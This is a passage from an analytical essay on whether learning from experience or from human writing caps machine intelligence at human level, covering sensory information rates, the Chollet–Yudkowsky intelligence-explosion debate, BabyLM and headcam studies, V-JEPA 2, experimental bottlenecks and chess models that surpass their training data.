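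Tasks that separate looking from acting give similar rates, so finger speed is not what limits them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study managed 5 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds managed 18. The highest rates on Zheng and Meister's list, for reading and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50 bits a second.

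At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours amount to 72 megabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could deliver that in six seconds. Estimates of the rate vary with where it is measured along the route from eye to action. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells at 1.6 gigabits a second for each eye. *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity, estimates that about a million bits a second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

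| Stage | Bits per second | Total in 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of both eyes | 3.2 billion | 23,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later figure | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7 terabytes |
| Reaching the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
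| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 72 megabytes |

The last figure is 1.6 million times smaller than the one in LeCun's later comparison. A fair comparison would also reduce the text to its information content. A token is about four characters of English, so at one bit per character, 30 trillion tokens hold about 15 terabytes. That is only about six times smaller than the raw count. By this measure, the language model receives about 200,000 times as much information as the child.

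Whether 72 megabytes is a reasonable estimate of what a child learns depends on what the rate of 10 bits per second measures. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the science journalist Carl Zimmer (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He found the argument for the lower rate convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

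Zheng and Meister address a related objection, that the brain might absorb far more than people can report. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw stripes at orientations spanning about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180, and this changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it had learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general features of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe, because they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

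This is convincing for the features they discuss, but not for learning how a dog looks from behind or how a wet towel folds. Nobody has measured how many bits that kind of learning takes, and a person can't recite it like a string of digits. The 72 megabytes is better read as an estimate of what a child could deliberately memorise, which is probably well below what the child learns.

Even the low figure does little to support the experience argument, because the main limit on information flow is inside the person. About a hundred million times as much information reaches the eyes as comes out in behaviour, and Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Limited storage doesn't explain it. They calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's connections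 could hold up to about 50,000 gigabytes. They suspect that evolution is part of the explanation. The first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time, so humans may have inherited brains that think about one thing at a time.

A machine could attend to every conversation in a room, go through a recorded year in a day, and pool what it saw with other machines. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of contests in the video game StarCraft have to slow programs down to a human rate of action to make the games fair. They also predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps doubling. This doesn't follow, because faster processing does not guarantee better conclusions. A machine also can't speed up the world it acts on, so it has to wait as long as a person does to see whether a seed will sprout.

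### Three frames of a falling apple

Discussions of how much an ideal reasoner could conclude from a small amount of sensory data usually start with *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In the story, stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit a second, in a world where people as able as Einstein are common. The message stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Physicists and code-breakers work out that it is a picture, projected from a space with more dimensions than ours. A second picture arrives ten years later, and by the time a third arrives, ten years after that, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

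Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis worth considering, though perhaps not the leading one.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. Each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 perfectly informative bits could narrow a million equally likely possibilities to one, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. His ideal for learning from data is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses. It favors simple hypotheses, so it would give the basic laws of physics, which are short when written as equations, a reasonable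 weight from the start. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear a quantity has a limit, they wrongly assume the limit must be close to what they are used to.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the passage is wrong, or at least misleading. He grants that a reasoner could learn a great deal from the first frames. From two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly, it could work out that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third would show that the apple's motion can speed up. After that, each new frame adds less, because the reasoner could already predict most of it.

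Suppose the webcam takes a frame every tenth of a second, and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres in the first three. Constant acceleration fits these positions exactly, but so does a law by which the apple falls three times as far in each interval as in the one before. A fourth frame would distinguish the two laws, because the first predicts a total fall of 44.1 centimetres by then and the second predicts 63.7.

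Other rivals are much harder to separate. According to Newton, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the centre of the Earth, so the apple's acceleration should increase very slightly as it falls. Over a drop of one metre, this changes its position by about 50 billionths of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. No number of ordinary frames would reveal the difference. The rule for updating probabilities, known as Bayes' theorem, shows what happens in that case. For two laws A and B and some data D,

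$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The left side is how much more probable A is than B given the data, and the last fraction is how much more probable it was before. If both laws predict the same frames, the middle fraction is 1, so the reasoner keeps its initial preference, however clever it is and however many pixels it has.

According to titotal, the video has simpler explanations than Newton's, such as that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Two apples side by side fall straight down with no visible attraction, because each pulls on the other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To infer that masses attract, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.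 When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The early evidence for general relativity came from telescope observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bent by the Sun. Titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in his example pictures are computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

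The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Einstein began from the observation that nobody inside a closed box can tell gravity from acceleration, which is the spaceship explanation that titotal offers as a rival. A reasoner that knew all of mathematics might well get from that explanation to general relativity. But titotal reads the claim as being about usable knowledge, and on that reading he is right, since thinking of a theory gives no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's story also can't settle how much sensory information people leave unused, because he invented both the message and the physicists' success.

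Their point of agreement matters more for the experience argument. According to titotal, an AI could definitely have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments. The limit he defends depends on which observations the reasoner has, and people have added to what their senses supply by building instruments, such as the telescopes they used to learn about Mercury's orbit. A machine that could design instruments and run experiments would be no more limited by its unaided senses than astronomers were.

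### What models learn from a child's experience

At present, people learn much more from a given amount of experience than machines do. Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, an extract from a 2019 book, describes a box that lights up only when someone puts the right objects on it. After one or two demonstrations, eighteen-month-olds understood that the two objects had to match and chose new matching pairs to make it work. The essay suggests that children learn so efficiently because they explore to find out what they want to know and because they learn from what other people tell them.

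Language provides the clearest numbers. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month for the speech a child hears. At that rate, a child would hear 60 million words by the age of five and about 200 million by twenty. A model trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as many words as the twenty-year-old has heard. This ratio overstates the gap in learning efficiency, because the model also learns chemistry, case law and dozens of languages. A better test is to train a machine on about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

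The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, does this for text. Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, taken largely from speech and other simple material. One test, BLiMP, pairs sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, chose correctly about 86 per cent of the time after training on 100 million words and about 81 per cent after 10 million. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time. GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on billions of words, scored a little over 80 per cent when BLiMP's designers tested it.

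So a machine can learn most of English grammar from a child-sized amount of text. But on a test of basic world knowledge, covering objects, space and social life, most of the 2024 entries did little better than guessing. Adding pictures didn't help, as no entry in the division for images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Many entrants also trained their models on the same text far more times than any child hears a conversation repeated, and in 2025 the organisers set a limit of ten passes.

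One of the 2024 findings was that, for a fixed amount of text, models trained with more compute tended to score higher. If experience alone set the limit, the extra compute would not have raised their scores.

Other researchers have used what a child sees as well as hears. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published the best-known study in Science in 2024. An Australian boy wore a light camera on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, which contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their network learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that didn't go together. The researchers did not label which word in an utterance named which thing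 in view.

The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" or "crib" and four frames to choose from. Across 22 words it was right 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per cent on the same test. The test favoured the smaller model, because CLIP had learned from tidy photographs and the test used blurred, cluttered frames from the boy's home. When the researchers switched to clean pictures of objects that the network had never seen, its score fell to 35 per cent. A two-year-old knows a few hundred words and can use them in sentences. But the boy had also had a hundred times as much experience as the network, and he could pick things up, ask for them and see what happened.

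Recording more video narrows the gap only slowly. Bria Long and colleagues released the first BabyView collection in 2024, with 493 hours of sharper video from children between six months and five years old. Models they trained on it got better at grammar, recognising objects and judging depth as the amount of video grew, but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially at vision. No experiment has yet trained a machine on a recording of one whole childhood. BabyView's 493 hours are only 3 per cent of LeCun's 16,000, and they come from many children.

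### A million hours of video

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from a much larger amount of video. It was trained on more than a million hours from the internet, about as many hours as 60 four-year-olds have been awake in their lives. Most of the detail in video is unpredictable, and a model that tries to fill in every pixel produces a blurry average, as The Next Web explains. V-JEPA 2 uses LeCun's solution, which is to predict an abstract summary of the missing part instead. It can therefore ignore how each leaf moves and still learn that the branch stays attached to the tree.

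The researchers then added less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to teach the model how actions change a scene. To plan a movement, the model predicted the results of many sequences of actions and picked the sequence whose result was closest to a picture of the goal. It controlled arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

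That is a real achievement for a system that learned mostly by watching, and it supports LeCun's view that video can teach a machine something useful about acting. But it is far short of what he says any ten-year-old can do, such as learning in minutes to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. On tests of physical understanding that Meta published at the same time, people scored between 85 and 95 per cent, and the leading models, including V-JEPA 2, scored well below that.

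A four-year-old understands the physical world better than V-JEPA 2 does, after a sixtieth as many hours of seeing it. Some of the difference may come from knowledge that evolution built in, and some from years of dropping, pushing and tasting things, which no internet video records. Whatever the mixture, the child shows that an hour of experience can teach much more than V-JEPA 2 learned from an hour of video, though nobody has shown that the child learns everything that hour could teach.

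## Whether copying the brain's way of learning copies its limits

Suppose engineers built a machine that learned as much from an hour of experience as a four-year-old does. According to the experience argument, it would still end up only about as able as an adult person. The argument has three steps:

1. A machine can be generally intelligent only if it uses brain-like learning, which copies features of the brain such as continuous learning from sensory experience over one lifetime.
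2. Brain-like learning gives any learner at most about human ability.
3. A generally intelligent machine will therefore stop at about human ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but "brain-like learning" can mean two things. It can mean a method, such as adjusting the connections between units after each new experience. Or it can mean all the conditions under which humans learn, with one brain of fixed size, working at the speed of nerve cells, in one body, for about eighty years. Those conditions might well limit a learner to human ability, but there is little reason to think every generally intelligent machine must share them. Machines may well need the method, but anyone who infers a ceiling from that has to explain why the method would stop working at the human level.

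Jeff Hawkins, a technologist and neuroscientist, defends the first premise in his book A Thousand Brains (2021). According to the book-summary service Shortform, he argues that researchers will reach AGI only if their machines imitate the neocortex, the large outer layer of the mammalian brain. A weaker version has more support. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI, and continual learning is one of the missing abilities that researchers are trying to add. Future machines may therefore learn more as brains do, but a machine can keep learning without being limited to a human lifespan.

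### Why experience might hold a mind back

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski calls his version "the argument from childhood". In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, he points out that even the smartest person starts life helpless and needs years of contact with the world. A machine might develop faster, but he gives three reasons why it might not be much faster. Real-world events take seconds or longer, however fast a processor runs. The first AI would have only people to learn from, so it would learn at a human pace. And more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so a very intelligent machine might need decades of care.

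Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of the brain. He thinks the neocortex builds a model of the world, and Publishers Weekly's *A Thousand Brains* quotes his central claim that "the entire world is learned". Engineers can give a machine the ability to learn such a model, but the machine still has to learn it. According to a reader's notes on the book, also titled *A Thousand Brains*, this takes time because it involves watching natural processes and building experiments and observatories. Hawkins therefore rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design and quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. According to *atb and the minecraft problem*, he thinks the idea relies on an incorrect notion of intelligence.

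These arguments are about how long learning takes. In the same talk, Cegłowski does suggest that human-level intelligence could be a trade-off and that a much smarter mind might be crippled by despair, but he offers no evidence, and the idea has nothing to do with childhood.

François Chollet's 2017 essay The impossibility of intelligence explosion made the stronger claim that surroundings limit the level an individual mind can reach. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Chollet compared improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He thought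 an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person of today.

If Chollet is right, the second premise holds even for a very large brain. The forum post *Limits to Learning* similarly draws on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, to argue that data set a fundamental limit on intelligence, whatever the mind is made of. Cegłowski adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. He is surely right that most of what an engineer can do depends on what other people have learned and built.

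### Different brains in the same surroundings

Chollet's claim implies that a better brain gains little if its surroundings stay the same. Comparisons between species come closest to testing this. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to spoken requests, at first better than the boy did, but she never learned to speak. Part of the reason is a chimpanzee's vocal tract, so later researchers taught chimpanzees signs. The animals learned a hundred or more signs but never combined them as freely as a three-year-old combines words. Human surroundings didn't give the chimpanzees human ability, which means that much of the difference must come from the learner.

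People might be able to learn more than monkeys and chimpanzees because they learn by a different method, in which case the difference would not be evidence about brain size. Hawkins's own theory makes this less likely. According to South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*, he suggests that the brain works on a universal principle that can adapt to any task. He builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit. All mammals have a neocortex. If its circuits are broadly similar across species, then monkeys, chimpanzees and people, who differ enormously in what they can learn, have very different amounts of similar learning equipment.

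The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is moderate evidence that a learner's size matters, and weak evidence about what would happen above human size. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but it also differs in its wiring and in how long it takes to mature. Elephants have brains about three times as large as ours but can't learn subjects like algebra, so size alone can't explain the differences in what species can learn.

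Comparing what the two species have built can also easily exaggerate the difference between them. *Limits to Learning* questions whether humans have passed the limits of other primates, given how much they owe to accumulated culture. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", their term for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A Moon landing is mostly evidence of techne. The chimpanzees raised among people are better evidence about individuals, because they had access to the same culture.

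Brain size in human ancestors increased over the last few million years. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the extra tissue helps survival and reproduction enough to make up for that energy. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. This counts against the idea that brains were close to a limit as they grew to human size, but it doesn't show whether a brain ten times as large would be much more capable.

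### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His main objection is that Chollet confuses needing some experience with needing a great deal of it. Every learner needs data to get from general expectations to the facts of a particular situation, but it doesn't follow that doing so takes thirty years rather than three days.

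He illustrates the octopus example with coin flips. Suppose one predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It does perfectly with a coin that really is biased that way, and it can never adapt to another. A second predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

If the second predictor starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, its first prediction is also 73 per cent. If both predictors then face a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the second predictor's estimate falls to about 13 per cent after 1,000 flips and to under 8 per cent after 10,000. Its built-in expectation slows its learning but does not limit what it can eventually learn. Yudkowsky says nobody knows whether the part of the brain that controls movement is more like the first predictor or the second.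 Even if it is like the first, people learn to fly aeroplanes by using the rest of their intelligence.

He responds to the cases of children raised without culture by arguing that nearly all human children have grown up among other people, so evolution did not select for a brain that could develop without them. The visual part of the brain also needs light in childhood to develop properly, but he thinks evolution would probably have removed this need if a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in the dark. So the cases show what a human brain needs, and other designs might need less.

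Chollet also argued that if a better brain brought proportionally greater achievements, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the major outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this to be a good test. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal, and he could not have had a complex new mental ability that others lacked. If an adaptation has ten necessary parts, and half the population has each one, only one person in 1,024 inherits the complete set. That is too rare for selection to favour the parts, so the whole species almost always shares its complex abilities. The smartest person may therefore be no better a guide to what machines can achieve than the smartest chimpanzee was to what people would achieve.

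His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that began with only the rules of Go, played against itself, and in three days was far stronger than any person. That refutes the general principle that no single learner can get much further than human civilisation has. It is weaker evidence about learning efficiency, because the program played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could play that many only because the rules of Go let a computer work out the result of every move exactly, and no such rules exist for medicine or politics.

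Yudkowsky shows that Chollet's examples don't establish a limit at the human level, but he leaves open whether one exists. He says at the start that he is judging only whether Chollet's arguments are valid. Weaker versions of much of Chollet's case still hold. A mind needs suitable surroundings to develop, its skills depend on what others have discovered, and a very capable machine with nothing to observe would learn nothing about the world.

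### Which advantages of machines help them learn

Most of a person's circumstances are fixed. People can't enlarge their brains or speed up their nerve cells, and when an expert dies, a student has to start from the beginning. Several of the machine advantages that Genewein and colleagues list let a learner get more out of the same learning method.

Copying most obviously affects Cegłowski's argument. If a machine did need twenty years of patient upbringing, this would delay only the first such machine, because every later copy would start with what the first had learned. Developers could also save copies during the upbringing and return to one from before a mistake.

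Machines can also share what they learn. In training, an algorithm calculates the gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each weight to improve the result. If many identical machines have different experiences, a central computer can average their gradients and send the same correction to all of them, so each machine changes as if it had learned from all their experiences. People have to put what they learn into words that others then have to interpret, which is especially hard for skills such as riding a bicycle.

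Replay lets a machine learn from the same recording many times. A person who watches a pan boil over sees it once and remembers a few details. A machine can train on the whole recording again a year later, when it has learned more about cooking, and might learn something it missed the first time. Replay can only help the machine extract more from the recording, since it adds no new information.

Watching recordings is not always a good substitute for acting. Genewein and colleagues warn that recordings can leave out the causes a learner needs to know. Suppose a cook takes a pan off the heat because it smells of burning, but the recording captures no smell. A robot trained to imitate the cook sees only when the pan comes off the heat. It may then take a pan off at random and treat its own action as a sign that the food was burning. If the robot cooked for itself, it would learn that its choice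 had nothing to do with the state of the food.

Simulation can supply experience faster than the real world does. Genewein and colleagues mention DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. Where a simulator is accurate enough, more compute allows more practice. But building an accurate simulator requires first learning how the real system behaves, and nobody can yet simulate whole organisms, economies or societies precisely enough to replace observation.

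### Ten thousand robots for one year

Suppose a company puts 10,000 identical robots in homes for a year and pools everything they learn. They would collect 10,000 years of experience, equal to 125 human lifetimes of eighty years. An accident that happens to one robot about once in a century would happen about 100 times across the group that year. No single person could learn as much about rare accidents from their own experience.

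MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) uses a medical example to question whether machines must develop as slowly as children. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records contains nearly 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. Adding people can't shorten a pregnancy, but a learning system can often divide its experience into parts and learn from them in parallel.

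Even so, 10,000 robot-years collected at once are less useful than 10,000 years one after another, partly because the robots repeat one another's experience. If they are learning how often a wet glass slips from their grip, 10,000 times as many attempts make the estimate only about 100 times as precise, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. A single robot with 10,000 years could stop practising with glasses once it was good enough and move on to something else. Robots working at the same time can't choose tasks based on what the others are about to learn. The company can reduce the waste by giving them different jobs, but it can't always predict which experience will be useful.

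Some skills also depend on earlier ones. A robot has to be able to grip a plate before it can practise stacking plates, and to carry a stack before it can practise carrying one upstairs. If the company retrains the robots every week, they have 52 chances a year to build on what they have just learned. An ability that takes 200 rounds of retraining would then take almost four years, and adding another million robots wouldn't shorten that unless the extra data let them skip some rounds. One robot on its own might need months for each round, so the group is still much faster, though not 10,000 times as fast.

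Finally, some things take a fixed time to happen. The robots can plant 10,000 gardens, but in one year none of them will see which plants survive a third winter. Similarly, a doctor with twenty years in one town has seen what became of patients fifteen years after an operation, which a single year of medical records can't show. Older records would help with old operations, but nobody can know the long-term results of a new one yet.

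So the value of pooling depends on what the robots are learning about. The 10,000 robots may learn almost as much about rare accidents and differences between homes as one robot that worked for 10,000 years, but they may learn little more about slow changes than one robot that worked for a year.

Pooling experience is also different from thinking together. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against thousands of people, who had four strong young players advising them. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, because speech conveys so little information. Copies of a machine could exchange far more. But Genewein and colleagues say it is still unknown how much identical language models gain from working together, since human groups benefit partly from having members who know different things.

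### Experiments that take as long as they take

Even a machine that learns faster than people has to wait for the results of physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues call one form of this problem the "embodied bottleneck". They raise it in connection with the abstraction barrier, the possibility that systems trained on human ideas can't form new ones, but it would apply to any machine doing science. An AI may come up with a new physical law or biological mechanism very quickly, but it has to test the idea against reality. Chemical reactions and moving heavy objects take time, and living things and weather systems are too complicated to simulate precisely for long. Hardware would then improve only as fast as real experiments allowed, even if the computers designing it kept getting faster.

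In a September Bloomberg column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) focuses on feedback. He argues that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because those fields have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Cancer research depends on experiments on living systems that take years to respond. More intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, he says, but it can't remove the wait for results.

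A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, makes this precise. If a fraction f of a project's time can't be shortened, and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

Suppose a new drug takes three years of thinking and laboratory design and seven years of trials in patients, so f, the share of the time that faster thinking can't shorten, is 0.7. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take seven years, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky is much more optimistic. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. By the formula, f would then have to be about 0.019, or only about a week of unavoidable waiting in a year-long project. That might be possible for researchers who can choose small computer experiments,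 but it is not realistic for medicine.

Progress can also come from choosing better projects or running more of them at once. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in trials, and a better researcher could choose candidates so well that five in ten succeed. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many useful drugs, although each trial would still take seven years. Running more trials at once would increase the number again. But neither improvement would shorten a chain in which each trial depends on the result of the one before, so ten such trials would still take seventy years.

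A good researcher can also replace a slow experiment with a quick one. Mukunda describes how the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was much faster than building 200 aircraft. Their better-funded rival, Samuel Langley, relied on models whose behaviour didn't carry over to a full-sized machine, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. So intelligence can reduce waiting by finding a quick test that is accurate enough, but only a full-size experiment will show for certain whether the test was accurate enough.

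Mukunda also concludes that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep climbing. He argues that people apply it first where feedback is fast, which leaves the problems where it helps least, and that discoveries become harder as a field matures. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that first-rate physicists now found it difficult to do even second-rate work. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on some problems, but not to expect the slowdown to begin when machines reach human ability, because problems that are slow for people are slow for every learner.

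Slow feedback limits how fast a learner progresses, but it doesn't by itself limit the level the learner finally reaches. A machine that could learn only one important fact about ageing every seven years would know a hundred after 700 years. Slow feedback does limit a person's skill, because life is short and a successor has to spend decades catching up. A machine that could be copied to new hardware would keep what it had learned and could continue from there.

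The delay can still matter a great deal to anyone waiting for a treatment, and it might look like a ceiling for decades. If machines stopped improving at medicine in the 2030s, they might have reached the limit of their ability, or they might be waiting for trials to finish. Continued improvement in subjects such as mathematics, where they can check answers without trials, would be one sign that they were waiting.

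## Whether learning from human writing holds a machine at human level

The argument that human data sets a ceiling is almost the opposite of the experience argument, in which a machine's own experience is what holds it back. If the limit is instead what people wrote or did, the machine's own experience is its way past human knowledge.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

In their 2025 essay, Welcome to the Era of Experience, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that a machine can become competent at many tasks by imitating people. But they think imitation won't produce new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because these are not yet in anything people have written. According to VentureBeat's summary, they expect AI systems to depend less and less on data from people and to improve by interacting with the world.

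Silver and Sutton also want the reward for each attempt to depend on the results of an action, not on an expert's opinion of it beforehand. Suppose a chef scores a machine's cake recipes by reading them. The machine will learn to write recipes that look good to the chef, and it will drop an odd recipe that would have made the best cake. If people bake the cakes and report how they taste, the odd recipe can get the top score. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each one.

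Their argument has a gap, because knowledge missing from human writing may still follow from what is in it. Probably nobody has written down the product of 48,271 and 90,653, but anyone who learned multiplication from other examples can work it out. A new theorem likewise follows from axioms in textbooks. So a machine that had learned from human text how to reason might go beyond what people know without new experience, and only experiments can show how far.

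### The abstraction barrier

A machine that learns from human writing might be limited by its concepts rather than its facts. This limit is the abstraction barrier, which Genewein and colleagues credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force over centuries by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them. Language models receive those concepts ready-made, as words. They are very good at recombining them but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Lerchner argues on philosophical grounds that computation cannot discover new basic concepts unless an experiencing agent connects physical reality to symbols. The practical concern remains even if he is wrong, because a system that could form new concepts in principle might still never learn to do so from text.

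Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if it were trained on as many tokens as today's models, but with their content limited to the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model, starting without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

They are surely right, but no scholar of 1680 would have got there either. People needed more than two centuries, along with new mathematics and new observations. A fairer test would be the next step. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r³. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published a rule for how strong a pull keeps a body moving in a circle. In modern notation, the acceleration is 4π²r/T². With kr³ in place of T², this becomes

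$$\frac{4\pi^2 r}{k r^3} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k} \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. A model that had read both books might well make that substitution, as the astronomer Edmond Halley did before Newton published his theory. It is much less clear that the model would think of Newton's larger idea, that the force holding the Moon in its orbit is the one that makes an apple fall.

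Nobody can run the experiment exactly as described, because people before Newton didn't write enough, but researchers have trained models on later historical text. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of small models for historical research, on 80 billion tokens each, with cut-off dates starting at 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. When they showed it examples of computer programs, it could write a few very simple ones, including a decoder it made by reversing the program for encoding a message. So a model can use a concept that its training text didn't contain, at least when someone supplies it.

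Neither model settles the thought experiment. Talkie learned from about 100 times less text than a leading modern model, and Ranke-4B from about 300 times less. Models of that size can't do original physics even when they train on modern books, so a failure by either one would prove little. A success would also be suspect, because later knowledge can leak into the training text through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones.

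### Predicting text and writing it

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in 2023. This weakens the case for a human-data ceiling, which owes much of its appeal to the premise that an imitator cannot beat the people it imitates. Suppose an author multiplies two prime numbers and writes "54,173,879 is 6,841 times 7,919". The author did one multiplication, but to predict the end of the sentence from the beginning, a model has to factor an eight-digit number. A chemist who reports a melting point only has to read a thermometer, while a model that predicts the number needs to know some chemistry. Training continues to reward better predictions long after the model knows as much as the author did, although the model is not guaranteed to find them.

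Language models passed people at predicting the next token some time ago. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked volunteers to guess the next token in passages from the web. The volunteers were right about 29 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 49 per cent of the time. The volunteers had little practice, and there are no professional token predictors to compare with the model. Still, GPT-3 wrote and reasoned much worse than most of the people it beat, so skill at prediction does not translate directly into other skills. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge if it only continued a text in the most realistic way.

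### Chess models that beat their teachers

Edwin Zhang and colleagues found one way for a model to imitate people without copying all their mistakes. In a 2024 paper, *Transcendence*, they trained language-style models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, with no information about which moves were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The first two nevertheless played at a rating of around 1,500. On the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,500 should take about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1,000.

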